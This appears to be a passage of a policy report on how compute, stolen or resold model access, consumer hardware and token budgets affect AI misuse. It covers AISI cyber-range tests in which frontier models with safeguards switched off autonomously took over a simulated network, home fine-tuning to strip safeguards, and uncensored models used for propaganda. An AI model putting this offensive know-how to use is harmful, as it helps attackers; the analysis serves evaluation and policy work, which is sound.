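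The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad has a narrower purpose. It gives operators that want more American chips a strong reason to find out where their large customers are headquartered. But a server with eight B300s is enough to run Kimi K2, and the rule's threshold of around 760 H100s is about 40 times that server's computing power, so the rule has almost no effect on ordinary hourly rental. Large providers already learn something about their customers from bank cards and business accounts, but some marketplaces accept cryptocurrency and may know little more about a customer than an email address.

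### Objections to identity checks

A rule that requires providers to verify the identity of foreign customers affects domestic ones too, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone. Millions of people who rent a machine to host a website or do coursework would have to hand over identity documents, which thieves could steal from the provider. Dissidents and journalists in authoritarian countries would have particular reason to worry about a record that links their names to their servers.

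Verifying a customer costs about the same whether they spend $20 or $20 million, so the burden of the checks would fall most heavily on small clouds and marketplaces with many small customers. American companies could also lose foreign business to competitors abroad that require fewer checks.

Supporters of identity checks can answer most objections by requiring them only above a certain threshold. Egan and Heim would exempt ordinary customers, and a company that rents thousands of chips can easily afford a check. But the threshold protects privacy by exempting small renters, and someone who wants to run an open-weight model for fraud or hacking needs only one server.

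Identity checks on every renter would cover people who rent a single server, but would help less than supporters might hope. Criminals can use false documents, front companies or somebody else's account, while honest customers bear the full burden. The checks seem worthwhile for large linked clusters, where there are few customers and the stakes are high. For a single server, the best argument for them is that they would give the police a lead after a crime.

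### Stolen and resold access

Some users avoid both the bill and the identity check by using compute that someone else pays for. Before AI models became valuable, thieves mostly used stolen cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that a group called TeamTNT had earned about $8,100 this way and cost its victims more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar it earned.

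Defrauding the providers directly can be more efficient. In 2021, Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud companies without paying and used it to mine cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million. A court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison in August 2025. At 2026 prices, $3.5 million would buy around a million H100-hours, though few providers would let a new customer owe them that much.

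Access to models is easier to sell than raw computing, because the buyer needs no technical skill. In May 2024 Sysdig described thieves using a victim's cloud account to reach Anthropic's Claude models, and calculated that such an intrusion could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day if the thieves used the account up to its limits. In January 2025 Sysdig found sellers offering a month of access to stolen model accounts for about $30. The owner of a heavily used account can therefore lose far more than the thief earns, as in the cryptocurrency cases.

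Much of the demand for stolen cloud accounts has been for uses other than hacking. The security company Permiso left one of its own accounts exposed as bait in 2024 and recorded more than 75,000 requests in two days, nearly all of them for sexual role-play. That December, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for selling access to its AI services through stolen customer accounts, which buyers used to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. It later named four people behind the scheme, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

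Attackers buy this kind of access too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre listed "illegal API resellers" and cheap open models among the reasons for the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency gave no figures for the size of the market. The published cases come from victims and security companies that noticed a theft, so they don't show how much theft goes undetected.

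Resold access is unreliable for a long operation because it ends when the victim sees the bill. It also saves little money on a model like V4-Pro, which is already priced close to zero. Thieves and resellers probably have more to offer buyers who want the strongest closed models or an account in someone else's name.

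## Consumer hardware

People who run a model on their own computer don't need to open or steal a cloud account. Some use a gaming graphics card, which combines a fast processor with a small amount of very fast memory. The best, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB. Others use a desktop such as Apple's Mac Studio, in which the main processor and the graphics processor share up to 512 GB of memory. Phones have a few gigabytes of free memory, enough for small models such as Google's Gemma 4 E4B. The smallest machines in this class are embedded computers, which are circuit boards that manufacturers build into robots, cameras and drones.

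The larger machines have become expensive. The RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 in August 2025. A year later the cheapest one in Germany cost more than €5,200, about two and a half times the list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). Prices for graphics cards in general rose by 35% in three months, as TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported in November. The Mac Studio with Apple's fastest chip starts at $5,499 with 96 GB of memory, and 256 GB costs another $4,000, according to the announcements and price tables collected in Tsai's *Mac Studio 2026* (2026). The total, about $9,500, is enough to rent Amazon's server with eight B300 chips for three and a half days.

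### Memory and the size of model that fits

A model runs well only if its parameters fit in memory close to the processor, because the processor rereads them for every token it generates. If that memory is too small, even a fast processor has to fetch part of the model from elsewhere in the computer, which can slow it down badly. A slow processor with enough memory gives the same answer but takes longer.

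The memory a model's parameters take up equals their number times the bytes each one occupies. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026, has 27 billion parameters. In the usual 16-bit format, each takes two bytes, so the model takes 54 GB, far too much for an RTX 5090.

Users can shrink a model by quantisation, which means rounding its parameters to less precise numbers. A 4-bit version averages about 0.54 bytes per parameter, according to Epoch AI, so Qwen3.6's 27 billion parameters take up about 14.6 GB. The card must also hold supporting software and the intermediate results the model stores for the text so far. Epoch AI allows about 9 GB for these with a text of 8,000 tokens. The total is about 24 GB, so the model fits on the card.

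The table applies the same calculation to two larger models. It counts only the parameters, so a machine needs some room to spare.

| Model | Format | Size of parameters | RTX 5090 (32 GB) | Mac Studio (256 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16-bit | 54 GB | No | Yes |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 4-bit | 14.6 GB | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion | 16-bit | 568 GB | No | No |
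| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion | 4-bit | 153 GB | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 4-bit | 540 GB | No | No |

Kimi K2 would be slightly too large even for the 512 GB Mac Studio. The owner of one could link two machines or compress the model further. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a version of V4 Flash that stores most of its parameters in about two bits each. This version takes up 80.8 GB, small enough for a laptop with 128 GB of memory.

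Compression makes models slightly worse. According to the same article, a 4-bit version typically loses one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. The 2-bit version of V4 Flash loses a little more. For comparison, Qwen3.6 27B scores 46 on the index.

### Speed

Once a model fits in memory, its speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read that memory. For a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters, the machine has to read about 40 GB per token, which limited Apple's best laptop of late 2024 to between 8 and 12 tokens a second. Many newer models require less reading because they have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters, so it runs much faster than a model of the same size that uses all of them, though it takes up as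 much memory.

RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash generated between 28 and 114 tokens a second on a 256 GB Mac Studio, depending on how much text it had to take into account. Even the slowest rate, about 21 words a second, is several times faster than most people read.

Graphics cards have less memory but read it faster. One owner's log, *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* (2026), covers a home server with two RTX 5090 gaming cards running a compressed Qwen-3.8-27B. The server handled eight requests at once at 141 tokens a second each. On one day in August, it spent under four hours generating about 2.25 million tokens. At the American electricity price and the power draw that the owner gives, the electricity for those hours cost about 35 cents.

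### How far behind the frontier a gaming card is

The best study of how good these models are is Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Somala and Emberson, August 2025). Somala and Emberson calculated the largest 4-bit model that would fit on the best gaming card of the time, and set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. They then drew one trend line through the scores of the best open models below the limit and another through the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between the two lines.

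| Benchmark | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1, which had scored 75% seven months earlier.

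The Intelligence Index includes the two exams, so the three shorter lags are not independent findings. The longest lag may be the most realistic, because Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and users' votes are probably harder to prepare for than a fixed exam, although votes depend on style as well as substance. Most of the small models' scores came from Artificial Analysis, which tests uncompressed models, so a 4-bit version on a consumer card would score slightly lower.

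Epoch AI had not updated the study by the end of October 2026, judging by the research listed in its *Open-weight models*. Its newer estimates, including a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, cover open models of any size, most of which need much more memory than a gaming card has.

Open models that run on consumer hardware have improved rapidly. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best open model that could run on a 128 GB laptop scored 10 on the Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, with the memory limit unchanged. Qwen3.6 27B, which fits on one gaming graphics card, scored only a point lower than the 2026 model. The article gives no scores for closed models, which also improved quickly over this period, so its figures can't be used to estimate how far open models lag behind them.

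### Long tasks

The exams in Epoch AI's study consist of separate questions with short final answers. An agent repairing a large program or investigating a company's accounts may work for hours, using other software and recovering from its own mistakes. An agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong may never finish, while the same error rate on an exam loses only 5% of the marks. Even a large open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, fell further behind in the British institute's long simulated attacks than in its short exercises.

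Long tasks also use more memory, because the model stores data on all the text it has processed. Epoch AI assumes 8,000 tokens of text in its figures. At 20,000 tokens, a common length for a single answer from the reasoning models of 2025, the stored data would grow from about 7 GB to 16 GB. Newer models store this data more compactly, and V4.1 Flash could work with 195,000 tokens on the Mac Studio, but a 32 GB card has much less room for it.

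Home machines have nevertheless started to run useful agents. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, Ahmad Osman said that a year earlier no model on a home machine could work successfully inside Claude Code. The first model that could do so came in July 2025 and needed at least four older gaming cards or one expensive professional card. By the time of the talk, a single gaming card was enough.

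Osman also predicted that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the best open models of mid-2026, would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models in the British institute's short tests, so the total lag would be nearly two years. Osman called the forecast conservative, but it is only one person's guess. Still, a lag of one to two years on difficult agent work seems more plausible than six months.

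### What a private machine can and cannot do

The main attraction of a home machine is privacy. A lawyer can search confidential files, and a journalist can translate leaked documents, without sending them to a company. A fraudster has the same privacy, because no provider can watch or stop any of these users. The police may still trace the emails that a fraudster sends or the money that victims pay, but no cloud company will warn them.

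Kembery (2024) argued in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that small models would weaken rules that rely on finding large stocks of chips. This now looks right for using models, since a capable model runs on hardware that millions of people own for games or video editing.

Owners can also adapt their models. Ordinary training takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. Qwen3.6 27B would therefore need around 432 GB. Dettmers and colleagues needed far less in the 2023 work described in the previous section, because they left the compressed model unchanged and trained only a small set of extra parameters. They also adapted a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB gaming card in under 12 hours, so people can adapt models this way at home, including to remove safeguards.

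Training a leading model at home is not feasible. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of an H100's speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take one card around 400,000 years, even if the model fitted in its memory.

Only people who can afford many machines can run many agents on consumer hardware. At eight requests per server, a thousand simultaneous agents would need 125 servers like the one in the log. Their 250 graphics cards would cost about $1.25 million at $5,000 each. Someone with that much money would usually do better to rent computing power.

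### Pooling machines over the internet

Several companies hope to train larger models by combining many people's machines. The main obstacle is again that the machines must constantly exchange data during training. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a company that develops this kind of training, states that internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than the links inside a data centre.

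Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates training time over a home connection that can upload 60 megabits a second. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, exchanging a single correction would take about eight days. A full training run includes about 235,000 corrections, so it would take around 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes these exchanges rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts communication 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse, but this drawback grows with the number of sites. Splitting a run among eight sites is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data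 centre. Developers can also make each message smaller by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes.

DiLoCo still requires every site to hold the whole model, so most home computers can't use it to train a large one. Pluralis divides the model among the machines and compresses the data they exchange by up to 100 times. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its best attempts, is easier to spread across machines because each can generate attempts on its own. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or groups of machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way.

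Training across separate sites is already normal for large companies. Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 across several of its own data centres, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such company projects from community training over the internet, which has no central point of control and so no single owner for a regulator to inspect or fine.

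The largest community training runs Epoch AI had found by the end of 2025 were Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis and the 40-billion-parameter Consilience from Nous Research. They used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training run used more than 1,500 times as much compute as the largest of them. At the end of 2025, Covenant AI was still training a 72-billion-parameter model. If trained on as much text as INTELLECT-1, it would use about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, within the same range.

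These figures are weak evidence about home computers. INTELLECT-1, for instance, was trained on the data-centre H100s described in the previous section. Epoch AI's closest example to home training is a 7.5-billion-parameter model that Pluralis trained through a volunteer network, with a method that can use gaming cards.

A much bigger volunteer effort is conceivable. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. The comparison is optimistic because Folding@home's computers worked on separate pieces of the problem and needed to communicate far less than computers training a single model.

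Community training runs have been growing about 20-fold a year and leading runs about 5-fold. If both trends continued, community training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will do so this decade, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough machines. A criminal or armed group would find this even harder, since it could hardly recruit thousands of strangers without attracting attention. Pooling machines is therefore more likely to help open projects release better models, which anyone could then download.

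### Onboard computers in drones

The war in Ukraine has given the smallest consumer-grade computers a military role. A drone that has to follow a vehicle needs a model that recognises objects in video rather than a large language model, and an object-recognition model can take up well under a gigabyte.

The main reason to put such a model on board is jamming, which often cuts the pilot's radio connection as the drone nears its target. With an onboard computer, the pilot can choose the target and leave the last part of the flight to the drone. Bondar wrote in a 2025 report for CSIS that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Such figures come from people close to the fighting and the industry rather than from controlled trials, so the true gain could be smaller.

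Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson modules, sold for robots and cameras, in several Russian drones. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, listed a Jetson TX2, a model from 2017, among the foreign parts in the Lancet attack drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a drone called the V2U contained a newer Jetson Orin on a board from the Chinese company Leetop. The agency believes that the V2U can find and select targets by itself and navigates partly by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Investigators can easily identify the parts in a captured drone, but they have more difficulty establishing how much the drone decides for itself.

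Ukraine uses similar technology. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit.

American controls on AI chips barely affect computers like Nvidia's Orin developer kits because the controls apply to much faster chips. Nvidia cut the price of its cheapest Orin kit to $249 in December 2024. The kit's module has about a sixtieth of an H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Lowering the speed limit in the controls far enough to include it would also cover a great many ordinary computers and phones.

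Separate sanctions forbid sales of such electronics to Russia, and Nvidia stopped selling there in 2022. But a factory in another country can buy Jetsons legally for delivery robots, and a reseller can send some on to Russia. Each drone needs only one, and a van could carry thousands. Sanctions can raise the price and delay deliveries, which matters to a country that wants very large numbers of cheap drones. They are less likely to stop the supply, since Chinese companies such as Rockchip also make small processors that can recognise objects in video.

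## How computing power sets the scale and tempo of an operation

An actor with more chips can run more AI agents at once, but each agent still takes about as long to finish a long task. Much the same is true of guided drones. An army that wants a thousand drones needs a thousand small computers, but buying more doesn't make any one drone reach its target sooner.

Computing power affects reach, scale and tempo. Reach is the hardest task a model can finish, scale is the number of tasks an actor can run at once, and tempo is how quickly one task ends and the next begins. Adding chips increases scale almost in proportion, but the effect on reach and tempo depends on the model and the task.

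### From chips to tasks

To process one token, a model multiplies each active parameter (each parameter it uses for that token) by another number and adds the result to a running total. Processing a token therefore takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter.

Take a model with 40 billion active parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion. Each token costs about 80 billion FLOP. An H100's rated speed is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. If the chip achieves 10% of that, it does 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which gives:

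2 × 10^14 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 2,500 tokens a second

A task of 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for its long simulated attacks, then takes about 11 chip-hours. A thousand chips could finish about 2,000 such tasks a day, and a million chips about 2 million.

| Chips | Tasks under way at once | Tasks finished per day | Time for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 17 | About 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2,200 | About 10 hours |
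| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 2.2 million | About 10 hours |

The ten-hour figure comes from *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026), which cites it as the duration of Claude Opus 4.6's best attempt at AISI's simulated company network. The number of tasks under way equals the number finished per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes.

The 10% figure is a rough assumption. Chips rarely get near their rated speed when they generate text, because their memory cannot supply data fast enough. Providers reduce this waste by processing many requests together, so that each reading of the model's parameters serves all of them. A busy data centre may do better than 10%, and a private server with a single user will probably do much worse. The calculation also holds only if the chips never sit idle and enough of them are linked to hold the whole model.

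A more serious problem is that the calculation treats all tokens alike. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces only 3.6 million in ten hours, so nearly all of the 100 million must be text that the agent reads, much of it repeatedly. Providers can store intermediate results for text the model has already read and skip most of the arithmetic the next time, which makes the estimate of 11 chip-hours too high. On the other hand, the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the earlier text, which grows with the text's length.

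Market prices provide a check. At the median advertised H100 price of $3.53 an hour, 11 chip-hours cost $39. The list prices AISI gives for a run of 100 million tokens range from $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro to about $85 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs more. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that its runs in a recent test used a median of 73.1 million tokens and cost a median of $168, which works out at $230 per 100 million tokens.

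The $39 estimate falls within this very wide range. V4-Pro's price would pay for only 20 minutes on an H100. Unless its provider sells at a loss, the model needs about a thirtieth of the estimated compute, most likely because of stored text. GPT-6.2 Astra's price would pay for 65 chip-hours, though some of that price is OpenAI's profit. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as a hundredfold difference in chips. A thousand chips might finish a few hundred long tasks a day with a large closed model, or tens of thousands with a very efficient open one.

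### Why more chips don't finish one task sooner

A model generates each token from the tokens before it, and an agent needs the result of one step before it can decide on the next. Extra chips therefore cannot start step 50 while step 49 is still running.

A provider can speed up each step a little by spreading the model over more linked chips, because each chip then has fewer parameters to read for every token. But the chips have to exchange results many times per token, and beyond a certain number of chips, these exchanges take longer than the time saved on reading.

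Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can run. If a share *s* of the job has to run at its old speed and the rest runs *k* times as fast, the job takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of the original time. In early 2026, Anthropic offered a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generated text up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. Suppose an agent spends eight hours of a ten-hour run generating text and two hours waiting for other software. At full speed, fast mode would cut the run to 5.2 hours. Even faster text generation could not cut it below two hours, because the waiting time would stay the same.

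Speed can also improve the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that produces tokens faster can do more reasoning in the same time. An actor with a deadline can use the extra speed to finish early or to have the model reason more.

A large stock of chips does save time in one way, by letting an actor run many attempts at once. In the test that Zorz describes, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, but the fastest of its 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An actor that started a dozen copies and stopped when one succeeded would wait about a third as long as for a typical single run. At roughly $10 an hour per copy, this would cost about $640 instead of $168. Against a real organisation, a dozen simultaneous intruders would also give the defenders much more to notice.

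Repetition can also help with tasks that a model usually fails. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 5%, 45 attempts give a 90% chance. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will lack it every time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that parallel attempts helped most with exam-like questions and least with tasks in which an agent has to work step by step on a computer.

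### Larger budgets and harder tasks

An actor can also use its compute for one long attempt. Until late 2025 this achieved little, because most models got stuck or lost track of the task, and mostly continued to do so when given more tokens. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that newer models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in ordinary tests.

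According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take more than 2 billion tokens per attempt.

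The runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes judging a budget by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as runs begin to succeed, and then rises again because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. An actor with limited money would do best with a budget near the point where cost per success is lowest, while one with plenty can spend more to attempt the hardest tasks.

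A small token budget limits long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose with the time a skilled human would take, across 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks. No model completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Exactly how token use grows with task length is less clear. AISI fits a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person 60 times as long should need at most 60 times as many tokens. But its rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, which is closer to a thousandfold increase. Human time is also hard to estimate. AISI first estimated that the company-network attack would take an expert 14 hours, and later raised this to 20.

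A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a given reliability. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, with a success rate of 80%, a twentyfold increase in the token budget (from 2.5 million to 50 million) lengthened the estimated horizon at the frontier about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14. A somewhat weaker recent model gained less in absolute terms, going from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

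The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Over the year that AISI studied, the horizon's growth trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A government that tests models on a small budget could therefore underestimate both what a rich adversary can do now and how soon a poorer one will be able to do it.

These results come from cybersecurity, where an agent can easily check whether something worked. McFadyen and colleagues, also at AISI, tested larger budgets in other fields. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests and measured the gain from going beyond the budget that other evaluators typically allow.

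| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
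| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software results are less discouraging than they look, because the typical budgets were already large and McFadyen and colleagues didn't increase them by much. On HealthBench, however, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

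The models also did better when they learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised scores by 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. In real operations, extra tokens probably help an intruder more than a propagandist, because an intruder finds out at once whether a password works, while a propagandist may never learn whether an article changed anyone's mind.

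Even with good feedback, an agent can use a large token budget on a poor plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents assigned to improve other AI models. On an easy mathematics test, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents mostly refined their initial strategy instead of finding a better one.

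Better models have so far improved results more than larger token budgets have. AISI compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on the simulated company network. With the same 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%. This gain required no technical skill from the person running the model, so anyone with the money could get it. But an actor stuck with an old model would have needed an implausible number of tokens to make up for 18 months of progress.

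### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. It represents the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had put a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but it deliberately left one out of Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

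AISI tested three OpenAI models. They received only a goal, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and had to work out the rest without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The test network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability, because such a streak would happen less than one time in twenty if the model's true success rate were below about 78%. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

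GPT-6.2 Astra worked almost three times as fast as its predecessor and cost less than half as much per success. The improvement came with the new model, so users needed no extra chips. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the public product. The network had automatic protection, but nobody was monitoring it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Although they had no login details, they effectively started with a foothold in the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that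 the next version will have separate tests for breaking in from outside and moving around inside.

The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and that the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network's small size and lack of real users may have made the task harder, since a real company has forgotten machines and careless staff for an intruder to exploit. AISI also didn't try to find the best setup for the models, and describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

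The absence of defenders is probably the most important caveat, because speed matters much more when somebody is trying to stop the intruder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests, the model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed against fully hardened targets. Irregular still concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

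Compute would hardly limit an actor who had GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. At $168 a run, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 attempts on networks of this kind. The limit is access, because OpenAI offers the more permissive version only to approved security specialists and monitors their use. That will change if somebody releases an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months may be a poor guide to when that will happen.

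People can also become the slowest part of an operation when tokens are this cheap. AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in one of its own computing environments. One model found a serious chain of flaws for under £150 in tokens, and the entire project used less than £1,000 worth. But the models also produced many unimportant reports, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could pick out the ones that mattered. Searching the source code had seemed the easiest method to set up, but it took the most human time. Attackers face a similar problem. The operators behind the 2025 campaign that Anthropic disclosed had to check Claude's findings because it had invented some of them.

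### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Real attacks have become faster and cheaper, but not much more sophisticated. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers used software that security professionals had developed for authorised testing to direct cheap open models or resold accounts.

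The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. But Martin reports that the weaknesses they exploited were old, and that the software did not let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. One of the tools was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

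The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is advice for defenders and gives no count of the attacks, so the size of the rise is unknown. Defenders can detect the agents fairly easily, so some of the increase may be in attacks that victims notice, although the NCSC sees enough evidence to treat the increase as real. The NCSC also warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

B200 rental prices rose between August and November, so cheaper chips cannot explain the timing. But tokens had become cheaper, and ready-made software had removed the need for much of the skilled work. Access to a good enough model and the software that directs it seems to have mattered more than the number of chips an actor had.

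Human attention used to limit how many organisations a small group could attack. A person could try a few targets a day, while an AI agent can try all of them. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password or an exposed service that might once have gone unnoticed for years. If they can search this easily, the number of successful attacks will depend increasingly on how many organisations have left such weaknesses in place. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen, so defenders still have a good deal of control over how many succeed.

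### A propaganda network with its own server

Propaganda needs even less compute. Since 2024, the American security company Recorded Future has followed a Russian network it calls CopyCop. The company believes John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Moscow, runs it with support from a Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence.

CopyCop publishes AI-written articles on websites that imitate local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. It originally used OpenAI's models. In September 2025 Recorded Future reported that CopyCop had moved to its own uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 and had set up more than 300 websites that year.

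The network's hardware seems to have been modest. When the US Treasury sanctioned the think tank in December 2024, it described a server that held the AI tools and their output. Russian military intelligence had paid to build and maintain the server and had contributed to the rent for the apartment where it was kept. According to the Treasury, the server was meant to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block the operation.

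By a rough calculation, the network would need little computing power. If 300 websites each published 20 articles a day, at 1,000 tokens per article, the total would be 6 million tokens a day. The home server with two gaming cards described in the previous section generated 2.25 million tokens in under four hours, so it could write a day's articles in about eleven hours. Owning a server made CopyCop harder to shut down, but it would have gained little from a server a hundred times as large.

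The network depends on influencers and other accounts to reach an audience. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined five false claims about France that the wider Russian campaign spread between December 2024 and March 2025, and counted about 39,000 social media posts and 56 million views. So a handful of stories brought in most of the known attention, while thousands of routine articles mainly made the websites look real.

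Views are a poor measure of influence because they include people who scrolled past, people who laughed and probably some automated accounts. In a 2025 study, Morgan Wack and colleagues found some evidence that AI text can be at least as persuasive as the text it replaces. An earlier website linked to Dougan published more after adopting OpenAI's models, and readers found its articles about as persuasive as before. But since writing articles now costs almost nothing, CopyCop's pace depends on inventing stories that people want to share and finding popular accounts to share them.

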